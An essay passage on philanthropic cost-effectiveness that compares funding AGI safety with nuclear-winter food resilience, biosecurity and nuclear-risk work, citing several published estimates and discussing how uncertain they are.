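Sandberg's average inputs imply a cost of about $0.8 million for food and $58 million for AGI safety. Replacing only the food figure with Buhl's $260 million makes AGI safety more than four times as cost-effective. So people who agree completely about AI can rank the two causes in opposite orders.

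Buhl compared her figure with a cost-effectiveness threshold of $500 million per 0.01 points. The project meets the threshold on her central estimate, but not at the unfavourable end of her interval. This justifies a closer look or a small grant to a strong team, but it is weak support for a large programme.

Estimates for other risks are scarcer. Denkenberger and colleagues mention one for biosecurity that is much less favourable than theirs for AGI safety or resilience. They add that this estimate was very conservative, so it doesn't show that biosecurity is a worse use of money.

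### The case for concentrating on AI

Many people who favour funding work on AI risk begin with the size of the risk. Ord, for example, estimates that an AI catastrophe is twice as probable as a full-scale nuclear war, which civilisation might well recover from.

Someone who counts only extinction could find a far bigger gap. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4 per cent chance that this leaves the world short of food, and a one-in-a-million chance that the famine kills everyone. The yearly risk of extinction is then 4 in 10 billion. In the survey version of the food model, about 0.25 per cent of humanity's future is at stake each year, which is more than six million times as much.

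Most of this gap comes from what each figure counts. The ALLFED survey covered every way a war could damage the long-term future, including a collapse without recovery and survivors with worse values. These are real possibilities but much harder to estimate than famine deaths. A donor who thinks civilisation would recover with its values intact should fund nuclear work mainly to save lives now.

*Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reason to put AI first. A significant fraction of the world's economy now goes into making AI more capable, but investors aren't putting tens of billions of dollars into creating superviruses, and private companies aren't racing to build larger nuclear weapons.

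AI also makes its developers richer until it crosses a threshold that nobody can locate in advance. The page compares this to a nuclear industry that earns more as it enriches its uranium further, up to some unknown level at which the fuel would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The page still does not recommend ignoring other issues.

This is a good reason to expect the danger from AI to grow faster than the danger from asteroids or volcanoes, and to act early, but it is weaker evidence about what the next grant will achieve. If companies are spending vast sums to make AI more powerful, a $10 million research project may be too small to matter unless it changes what those companies or governments do. Companies also pay for some safety work because they want products that customers can trust, while hardly anyone can make money from preparing for a nuclear winter.

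Shulman and Thornley's argument from the interests of people alive today also supports more spending on AI safety even when AI risk is considered alone. If we again value a life at $10 million, cutting a 1 per cent risk of death by a tenth is worth $10,000 per American. Spread over 20 years, that is $500 a year each, or about $170 billion a year for the whole country.

That is hundreds of times Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2025. But the calculation compares spending on AI safety with ordinary consumption, and it would support the same spending on any other risk that was as large and as easy to reduce. So it is a case for a bigger total budget, but it doesn't show that money should move from pandemics to AI.

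### Funding the dangers that AI makes worse

People might use AI to build pathogens, or AI might make a nuclear war more likely. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, recommends that the foundation consider funding work on these dangers as well as on the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

The essay starts from forecasts on the website Metaculus. Forecasters gave a 38 per cent chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46 per cent chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying these gives a 17 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe. Dividing that by a 65 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 gives a 26 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by that date.

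The authors then divided the 26 per cent among 16 scenarios, which differ in how intense competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system dominates, and whether AI shares human goals. For each scenario, they estimated how likely people were to lose control and whether humanity could recover.

| Outcome if AGI arrives by 2070 | People lose control of AI | People stay in control |
|---|---|---|
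| Existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Catastrophe with recovery | 3.3% | 10.9% |

On these figures, about half of the existential risk from AI would remain even if nobody lost control of an AI system. The essay suggests giving leaders more time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, limiting the use of AI in research that could help make biological weapons, and strengthening international rules on those weapons.

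The near-even split is fragile because it depends on the authors' judgement at dozens of points, and they used single values instead of ranges. They say that a proper analysis of the uncertainty might overturn the conclusion. Their first step also assumes that AI can't cause a catastrophe before 2100 unless AGI arrives by 2070. The 6.0 per cent covers every existential catastrophe in which people keep control of AI, so nuclear war and pandemics account for only part of it.

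The essay also estimates the size of each danger but not how much a dollar would reduce it. Even if nuclear war and pandemics made up all of the 6.0 per cent, that wouldn't justify giving them half the money. Still, the essay's main recommendation doesn't depend on an even split. If these dangers made up only a fifth of the existential risk from AI, some work on them could easily be a better use of the next dollar than another grant in a crowded part of AI safety. Giving leaders more time to check a nuclear warning would also help if a false alarm had nothing to do with AI.

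### What a funder can still infer

Each of these estimates is the product of several numbers that nobody has measured. If five of those numbers are each three times too high, the estimate is 243 times too high. Estimators who share assumptions can make the same mistake, so agreement between two versions of one model is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

These estimates leave huge uncertainty about how much money AI work can draw from other risks before total risk rises. If a food dollar removes 400 times as much risk as an AI dollar, total risk rises once each extra AI dollar displaces more than about a quarter of a cent of food work. If Buhl's central estimate is right and the AI figure is $58 million, each extra AI dollar could displace more than $4 before total risk rose. These figures are too uncertain for a foundation to use in choosing between giving 15 and 20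 per cent of its budget to other risks.

The amount of money matters more than the overall ranking of the causes. In both papers and both versions, preparation loses most of its advantage between the first dollars spent and the last. A funder with $500,000 therefore has a better case for supporting a field that receives almost nothing than a funder with $100 million has for moving the full amount into that field. The first dollars may also pay for unusually cheap work, such as making sure governments know which emergency foods exist.

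Both papers suggest using early grants partly to find out whether larger ones are worthwhile. A pilot can show how quickly a factory could switch to making food and whether the work goes over budget, which was one of Sempere's doubts. Funders will still have to judge what share of humanity's future a nuclear war would destroy, because a pilot can't measure that. The survey's estimate of that share and Sandberg's differed by a factor of six.
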